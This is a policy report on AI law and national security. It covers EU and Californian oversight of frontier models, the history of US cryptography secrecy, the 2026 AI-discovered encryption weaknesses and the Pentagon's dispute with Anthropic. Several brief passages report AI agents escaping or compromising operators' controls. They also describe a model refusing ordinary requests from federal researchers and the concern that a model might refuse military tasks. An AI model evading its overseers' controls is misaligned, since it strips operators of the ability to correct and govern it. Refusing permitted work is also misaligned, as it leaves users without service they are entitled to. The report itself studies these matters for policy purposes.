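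The agencies also define an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. An action that an attacker tricks the agent into taking counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The Hugging Face breach fits the definition well. A harmless escape would also fit, because the definition doesn't require death, injury or serious damage, whereas the European and Californian ones largely do. A separate category covers near misses.

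Companies should first make any reports that existing law requires, then share what they know about the agents' behaviour with the NSA and CAISSI (the new name for CAISI, NIST's testing centre). This sharing is voluntary, and no agency checks whether companies do it.

The practices could still have legal effects. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits. That is plausible, since American courts often consider published standards in negligence cases. But a court would apply them after someone had suffered harm and sued. An escape that causes no damage, or one that the company keeps secret, would probably never reach a judge.

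### Internal deployment

Suppose the company finishes testing its model and, before selling it, uses it to write software for its own engineers. Recital 97, one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and this frontier model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. The company might still argue that it has no obligations yet, because the Act's articles apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, and recitals are not binding by themselves.

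California has the clearer rule on internal use. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

The public cannot read these summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The state can see that a company has assessed its internal models, but it cannot stop the company from using them, and outside researchers cannot check the reasoning.

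### Release

Once the company offers the model to European customers, it must meet the AI Act's duties in full. It must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model poses a systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists such risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

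The company does not need a licence to release the model. After release, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, or order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines on model developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

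These powers are considerable on paper, but the AI Office has only about 125 staff, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough. The office also needs access to the models. After the US export order in June, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos. An anonymous EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

California requires a transparency report when the company releases the model, including summaries of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The law lets the company release a model that its own assessment shows to be dangerous, as long as it follows its framework and describes the risks honestly. Federal officials may also test the model before release, under a voluntary scheme.

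### Military use

Suppose a European defence ministry builds the model into a system that selects targets from drone footage. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). This exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor operates the system.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 24* explains that the Act still covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes. The Act also applies to a military system when someone uses it for civilian or police work, but no longer applies to a civilian system when an army adopts it for defence. The company therefore keeps its duties for the general model, which it still sells to civilians, but the ministry's targeting system is outside the Act.

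It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that the company trains solely for an army. The military exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusion mentions both systems and models. Read literally, the Act might still apply to such a model, though governments would strongly resist if the Commission tried to enforce this.

The boundary between national security and public security is also uncertain. The Act covers a police force hunting for terrorists but not an intelligence service doing the same, even if both use the same software. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion is hard to reconcile with EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government's national security aims do not by themselves exempt it from EU law when it orders telecoms companies to hand over data.

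California's SB 53 reaches a similar result in a different way. It excludes "Lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. A contract that forbade the developer to disclose an incident would probably override the duty to report it to the state.

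Military use of AI is still subject to the laws of war, legal reviews of new weapons and procurement tests. But the defence ministry usually carries out the reviews and tests itself, and outsiders seldom see the results.

### The case for the exclusions, and the reply

The EU had a constitutional reason to leave military systems out of the AI Act. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments were very unlikely to accept a law that let Commission officials inspect their weapons. Recital 24 of the Act adds that public international law is the more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

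Secrecy is another reason, since an incident report from a military network could reveal to an enemy which systems are vulnerable. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, warns that a public register of AI models could help an attacker even if it leaves out military tools, because it could list the commercial models those tools are based on.

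The research exclusion in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act protects academic freedom. According to Recital 25, the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. Most experiments with AI are harmless, and having to document every one would burden universities and small companies most.

Critics reply that the line between civilian and military AI hardly exists. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) cite Palantir, a software company that demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war. They argue that developers share responsibility for such uses because they can reasonably foresee them. They also argue that developers should test for military capabilities and monitor for military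 use.

Cheverton takes a similar view of the boundary in a paper sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI. She calls the exclusions "porous" and warns that rules for general-purpose models will affect the tools available to armed forces, even though military uses are exempt. She worries that civilian law will restrict the military too much, while Trusilo and Danks worry that it does too little, but both arguments depend on civilians and the military sharing the same models.

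The AI Act's exclusion of military systems matters most for safety defects. A model that evades its operators' control in a military network may also be running in hospitals and banks, but the Act does not clearly require anyone to tell the AI Office about the incident, because it happened in an excluded system. Governments' authority over national security is a good reason to let them decide how their forces use AI, but not to keep a defect in a civilian product from the civilian regulator. A report could protect military secrets by leaving out where and how the army was using the model. Access could also be limited to officials who need to see the report, as California already does with developers' internal-use summaries.

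Academic freedom is a strong reason to exempt a student who studies a small model, but a weak reason to exempt a company that tests hundreds of agents built to hack. The AI Act excludes both before release because its exclusion depends on the stage of the work. The biology policy applies based on what an experiment might produce. A similar rule for AI would leave most research alone but still require a review of tests like the one OpenAI ran in July.

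## What happens when a company's research produces a national security secret?

The company usually decides who learns about it. The US government can classify its own information, and it can keep nuclear weapons research secret no matter who does it, but it has no similar power over a mathematical discovery that a company makes with its own money. Officials first ran into this limit in the 1970s, when university researchers took up cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. They ran into it again in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet.

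### Cryptography outside the NSA

For about 25 years after its founding in 1952, the National Security Agency (NSA) had American cryptography almost to itself. The agency intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, so it employs both codebreakers and code designers. It published almost nothing about either kind of work during those years.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, devised a practical system called RSA. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers, which a computer can do in an instant. Nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

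Companies were also entering cryptography, because banks needed to protect electronic payments. IBM designed the cipher that became the federal Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and the work left it with a secret much like the one AI companies hold now. By 1974 its designers had found a powerful way to attack ciphers, later called differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small changes in a message alter the encrypted text. They strengthened their cipher against this attack. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the reasons for the design secret, because explaining them would have revealed the technique.

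Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, described this in IBM's research journal in 1994. By then two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, had rediscovered the technique and published it. The secret had lasted about 16 years. According to Coppersmith, IBM kept it by agreement rather than under an order.

### The 1977 letter

On 7 July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new research on cryptography. He warned that articles and conference talks on the subject might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which controlled arms exports. The Munitions List covered encryption equipment and related technical data, and a footnote in the regulations required anyone publishing such data to get government approval first. Foreigners read the IEEE's journals and attended its meetings, so on this reading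 a lecture could count as an arms export.

Meyer wrote as an ordinary IEEE member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but reporters at *Science* soon found out. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry accepted this. The letter still affected how universities handled the research. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper until its lawyers had considered the matter. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than students, so at a conference at Cornell University that October, Hellman presented two papers for his students, who stood beside him in silence.

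In a memorandum of 11 May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the rule requiring private scientists to get approval before publishing cryptographic ideas violated the First Amendment. The public learned of the memorandum only in 1980, and the State Department did not drop the footnote containing the rule until 1984.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The government has a firmer legal basis for imposing secrecy when a researcher applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in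 prison. The inventor can claim compensation, but must prove the loss.

The Invention Secrecy Act applies even if the government paid for none of the work. In April 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on two private patent applications in cryptography at the NSA's request. One was from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, who had designed an encryption device. The other was from Carl Nicolai and three partners in the Seattle area, who had built a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the press covered both cases. The government lifted the order on Davida's application within about two months and the order on Nicolai's in October.

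The orders failed because they were embarrassing and because other researchers were freely publishing similar work, not because either inventor had won in court. Most secrecy orders cause no such trouble. More than 5,000 have been in force in recent years, most of them on inventions the government paid for.

### Voluntary review

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In January 1979, in the first public speech by a head of the agency, he argued that the uncontrolled spread of cryptographic research endangered national security because foreign governments might learn to protect their messages from the NSA or to attack American ones. At his request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a panel of academics and the agency's general counsel.

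In February 1981, the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication for a two-year trial period. If the agency wanted changes, it would have to explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser from names nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and the author could still publish.

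Davida sat on the panel and dissented. He thought the harm to research outweighed any gain in secrecy, and he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The system never became compulsory. Some researchers sent in papers, the NSA asked for few changes, and the practice faded as the field grew and more of its authors lived abroad.

### Encryption code in the courts

In the 1990s the dispute shifted from papers to software. Phil Zimmermann, a software developer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated for about three years whether he had broken the arms export rules, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

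The State Department's distinctions were hard to defend. In 1994 it let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook that contained the source code of several ciphers, but required a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in 1996, largely because he thought courts should not second-guess such decisions.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish a cipher he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials at first treated both as munitions. In 1996 a judge in San Francisco held that source code is speech, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech in advance. The appeal ended without a final ruling.

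Meanwhile, on 15 November 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. He stated in the order that officials controlled encryption software for what it could do, not for any information it might convey. This was partly an answer to Bernstein, because a rule about a tool is easier to reconcile with the First Amendment than a rule about ideas. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed anyone to publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

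By then, academic and commercial cryptographers could work largely as they pleased. But these disputes were mainly about methods of protecting messages, which the government objected to because they worked too well. The discoveries of 2026 concern ways to break encryption that almost everyone uses.

### The weaknesses of 2026

In a joint account, OpenAI says its researchers and Anthropic's were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone found them. Both companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to respond if the tests reveal a problem.

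The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography. These safeguards are essential because someone with access to a similar model might find the same weaknesses, even if the companies keep their own findings secret.

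OpenAI was apparently worried before the public knew anything. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, ordered employees in the middle of November to stop running its models on mathematics that might defeat encryption, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet".

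Outsiders know little about how serious the findings are. According to Faisal, two people familiar with them told the Financial Times that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites and banks. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger.

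### Anthropic's published papers are a separate matter

On 30 November, two days before the US government's warning, Anthropic published four papers on another branch of cryptography. Many people thought the warning was about these papers, but a US official said it concerned a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

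The papers are about post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and similar systems, so NIST has approved replacements. The most important of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattices have extra structure, which makes the codes faster and the keys shorter but might help an attacker. Anthropic's models found a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices.

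The attack has no practical use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found that it would need more computation than known attacks on the two main standards (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*). No existing quantum computer could run it. Anthropic nonetheless said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

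| | Undisclosed weaknesses | Lattice papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered by | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Anthropic |
| Concerns | Some cryptography now in use | Mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards |
| Made public | That the weaknesses exist, but not the methods | Four papers, on 30 November 2026 |
| Outside assessment | US and British governments | A panel of independent cryptographers |
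| Present danger | Not "immediate and widespread", according to US agencies | None in practice |

Anthropic handled the lattice findings much as a careful academic might. It shared them privately with several cryptographers in November and with the US government, then waited for an independent assessment before publishing. Rumours still got out, and *Nature* ran a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Knodel criticises commentators who did not wait for the papers, and points out that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break a code that relies on it.

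### Two statements on one day

On 2 December the US government issued two statements about the undisclosed weaknesses. In the first, the NSA called the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It urged operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards. In its guidance, the agency told them to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved for such networks. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix at once.

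The NSA issued the second statement jointly with the White House's national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and it was much calmer. After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Much of the statement praises American technology companies and describes the government's partnership with them.

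The statements do not strictly contradict each other. A threat can be significant without being immediate and widespread, particularly for a spy agency whose information must stay secret for decades. Foreign governments are already collecting encrypted messages that they hope to read later, and better encryption next year will not protect a message they copied this year. The NSA was addressing the operators of the most sensitive networks, while the joint statement had to avoid causing panic among everyone else.

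But a bank or hospital reading both would struggle to know how fast to act. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened the methods it wants removed. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people not to underestimate the warning. Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and reports that he could not yet give all the details. Cloudflare was one of eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, that endorsed the government's advice that evening.

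OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first intended, and Cloudflare aims to finish in 2027. The government's timetable is slower. A June 2026 executive order requires agencies to protect their most important systems by 2030, with digital signatures following in 2031, and the rest by 2035. According to the joint statement, the administration has sped up this work since June.

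### The reported request to pause research

*La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (Lausson, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding weeks to suspend their research on cryptography. According to the newspaper's sources, described as people familiar with the matter, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team at each company that would coordinate closely with the NSA. The NSA has also spent months running its own AI tests on cryptographic standards and has not shared the results.

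Accounts differ on whether other reporting supports the claim that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research. Faisal writes that the claim rests on unnamed sources in a single outlet, but Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, says the Financial Times reports the same thing. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by 4 December, and it is not known whether the companies agreed to it.

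In its later statement, OpenAI does not mention a request, but it repeats cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the report is accurate, OpenAI seems to be politely answering the NSA.

### Could the government have required a report?

No US law clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the government what they had found. Biden's revoked executive order would have come closest, because it required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests. A discovery in a company's own laboratory is also not an incident under California's or the EU's AI laws, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

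Cybersecurity law has the same limitation. Its reporting duties generally apply to break-ins or flaws in a company's own products, but these weaknesses are in mathematics that nobody owns. Anthropic, which recently went public according to CBS News, must tell investors about some business risks, but securities law imposes no general duty to publish research results.

China has gone further. Since September 2021 it has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and it restricts the sharing of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations. The rule gives the Chinese government early knowledge of weaknesses that its hackers might use. The rule also concerns products, so it is unclear whether it would cover a purely mathematical discovery.

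The U.S. government learned of the discovery in 2026 because two companies chose to report it. They had good reason to, since they depend on the same encryption as everyone else and the Commerce Department had shown in June what it could do to an uncooperative developer. A smaller company, or one that hoped to sell the discovery, might have kept it secret.

### Could it have required silence?

A secrecy order would work only if the company applied for a patent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it applied for one. Doing so would be odd, because US courts do not allow patents on abstract mathematics, and a patent is of little use to a company that wants nobody to carry out the attack.

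President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information about cryptology, but only if it is "owned by, produced by or for", or under the control of, the US government. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, though a way to break common encryption plainly has one. The government can classify its own analysis of what the companies reported, and a federal statute makes it a crime to reveal classified information about codes, but neither power makes a company's original finding classified.

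That could change if the company worked with the NSA. The government can classify results that a company produces under a federal contract, and can require the people who see them to hold security clearances. The small teams that The New York Times described might work this way, although that is not in the reports. If they do, OpenAI could still legally publish what it discovered by itself in the autumn, but perhaps not what its team discovered with the agency afterwards. The clearance rules would also exclude many of the foreign researchers that American AI companies rely on.

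The "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act would avoid all these difficulties, but it covers only nuclear information. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a House committee report from December 1980, examined secrecy orders, nuclear secrets and cryptography, but 46 years later Congress still has not passed an equivalent rule for cryptography.

Export law covers part of the problem. The dual-use list includes products designed to defeat encryption and the technology required to develop them. Details of an attack might qualify, and the company could then need a licence to share them with a cryptographer in France, unless an exception applied. But because published information is excluded, the company could put the same details on its website. The law is therefore stricter about telling one trustworthy foreigner than about telling the whole world, when a sensible secrecy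 policy would do the reverse.

The Commerce Department might try to close that route with an "is informed" letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. A letter forbidding publication would raise the constitutional question that the Justice Department answered in the scientists' favour in 1978.

As a last resort, the government could ask a judge for an injunction. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and several justices noted that Congress had not authorised such a ban. Some suggested that they might rule differently if publication would surely cause direct and immediate harm. The government would have a far stronger case for blocking working instructions for breaking the internet's encryption. But it would have to learn of the planned publication in time, and its own statement that there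 was no immediate and widespread threat would not help its case.

### The case for coordinated secrecy

The best argument for keeping the methods secret is that defending against them takes a long time. A software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, so researchers commonly give companies about 90 days before they publish. But replacing a type of encryption means changing browsers, bank cards, cars and satellites, some of which nobody can update remotely. If the companies published an attack now, criminals might be able to use it for years.

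Secrecy also does the public fairly little harm if people know what to do. Operators do not need to understand the weaknesses to install the new standards, which rely on different mathematics. In the IBM case, users of the Data Encryption Standard were protected against differential cryptanalysis for years without knowing that the attack existed.

Limiting the number of people involved also makes a discovery easier to protect. CBS News points out that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hackers, who could steal a new attack from the laboratory that discovered it. Each researcher with access is another person hackers could target.

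### The case for open research

Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics. But she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would leave everyone less sure which codes are safe. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories.

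Goldwasser has a commercial interest, which Fortune discloses. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Such products generally rely on lattices, so the company benefits if customers keep trusting lattice cryptography. This is a reason for caution about her reassurance on Anthropic's papers, but it hardly affects her argument about research, because many cryptographers without such an interest have made the same argument since the 1970s.

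Past cases offer mixed support for her claim about containment. IBM's secret lasted about 16 years. British government cryptographers discovered the essentials of RSA in 1973 and kept them secret until 1997, but the MIT team found the system independently only four years after the British discovery. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, if OpenAI's "recent months" is accurate. OpenAI has not said whether they found the same ones. Even so, other developers will presumably soon have equally capable models, and 16 years would be a very optimistic estimate of how long such a secret would last.

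Secrecy therefore gives the government time, but perhaps not much. Companies that finish upgrading in 2027 may be safe before anyone else makes the discovery, but an agency that takes until its 2035 deadline very likely won't be.

Halting research is harder to justify than keeping methods secret. The NSA is telling the whole country to adopt standards based mainly on structured lattices, and Anthropic's papers slightly reduced confidence in those lattices. If AI can find a much better attack, people need to know before everyone has paid to switch. Pausing all cryptographic research at the two companies would delay the search for such attacks. The NSA might do this work instead, but it keeps its results secret, so other governments and companies would have to trust its conclusions without being able to check them.

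Not everyone will trust the NSA, because its job includes reading foreign communications and it can benefit from weaknesses that others have not repaired. While IBM was designing the Data Encryption Standard, the agency helped to strengthen it against one attack but also persuaded the company to accept a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. In 2014 NIST withdrew a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the method contained a deliberate flaw. The agency's public advice in December urged everyone to upgrade, which suggests that it does not mainly want to exploit the weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check whether it has told them everything that matters.

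The 1981 panel partly addressed this problem. Its scheme required the NSA to give reasons for a request, and a committee drawn mostly from outside the agency could tell an author whether those reasons were sound. Nothing in the 2026 reports suggests a similar arrangement for OpenAI and Anthropic. A small committee of cleared cryptographers could examine the weaknesses, advise on how long to withhold the methods, and say publicly whether the official warnings were fair. It could be useful even if its discretion were imperfect. While outside experts were reviewing the lattice papers, a rumour leaked that something had happened, but the attack itself did not leak.

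## How do national security agencies and AI companies depend on each other?

National security agencies depend on a few companies for frontier models because the agencies do not build comparable ones. In return, the companies get revenue, help against foreign spies, and regular access to senior officials. In 2026 the Pentagon broke with one supplier, Anthropic, which would not let it use the Claude models for every lawful purpose. Removing Claude from military systems took months, and two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a security risk.

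### What each side gets

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks.

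The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of a later lawsuit. According to the order, Anthropic only supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and cannot see what the military asks Claude, alter the model or switch it off.

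National security contracts bring AI companies little direct revenue. Google's planned spending on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone is about a thousand times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. But defence contractors also buy AI models, and many would drop a supplier that the Pentagon had banned. Anthropic told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars this way, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

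The government also knows things that the companies can't find out on their own, such as which foreign agencies are trying to steal their model weights. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and better security for data centres. One stated aim is to stop rivals from copying models through distillation.

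Companies that work with the agencies also gain some influence over policy, though this influence is hard to measure. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before offering it to anyone outside the company. Officials who rely on such briefings learn about a model's capabilities and dangers largely from the company that sells it.

### How this differs from buying a weapon

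The Pentagon gets a commercial AI model as a finished product, and no government inspector has followed its training or checked its data. The maker of a fighter aircraft, by contrast, works to the Pentagon's specification, and government inspectors visit the factory.

Before each new version of Claude went into operational use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model gave it prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Testers can learn how a model handles the situations they think of, but they cannot inspect its weights for a hidden fault the way an engineer can X-ray a wing for cracks.

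### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic allowed the Pentagon uses that it denies ordinary customers, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But its usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

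In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for staff. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. His main concern about surveillance was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's limits on these uses unacceptable.

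Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. These threats were contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

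Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

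Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the official reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to the company's terms of service and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

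### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
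| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in early December 2026 | Court has permanently barred the designation | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had provisionally ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. By August the government had largely abandoned its claim that the company could interfere with Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and due process by giving it no hearing beforehand. The law requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures, and nothing in the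 record showed that it had. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic also had no basis in the statute.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during the U.S. war with Iran.

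In September the majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the designation. They wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would train a future version to refuse military ones. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

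Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that she thought this law also required malicious intent. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and both results can stand because the statutes differ. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, since both courts examined the same decision on the same record.

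The majority's evidence looks thin beside Lin's account of the same incidents. One was Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a federal agency. Lin identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Another was a report that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. According to Lin, an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. But each new Claude model must pass the Pentagon's tests before operational use, so the Pentagon can keep the old one.

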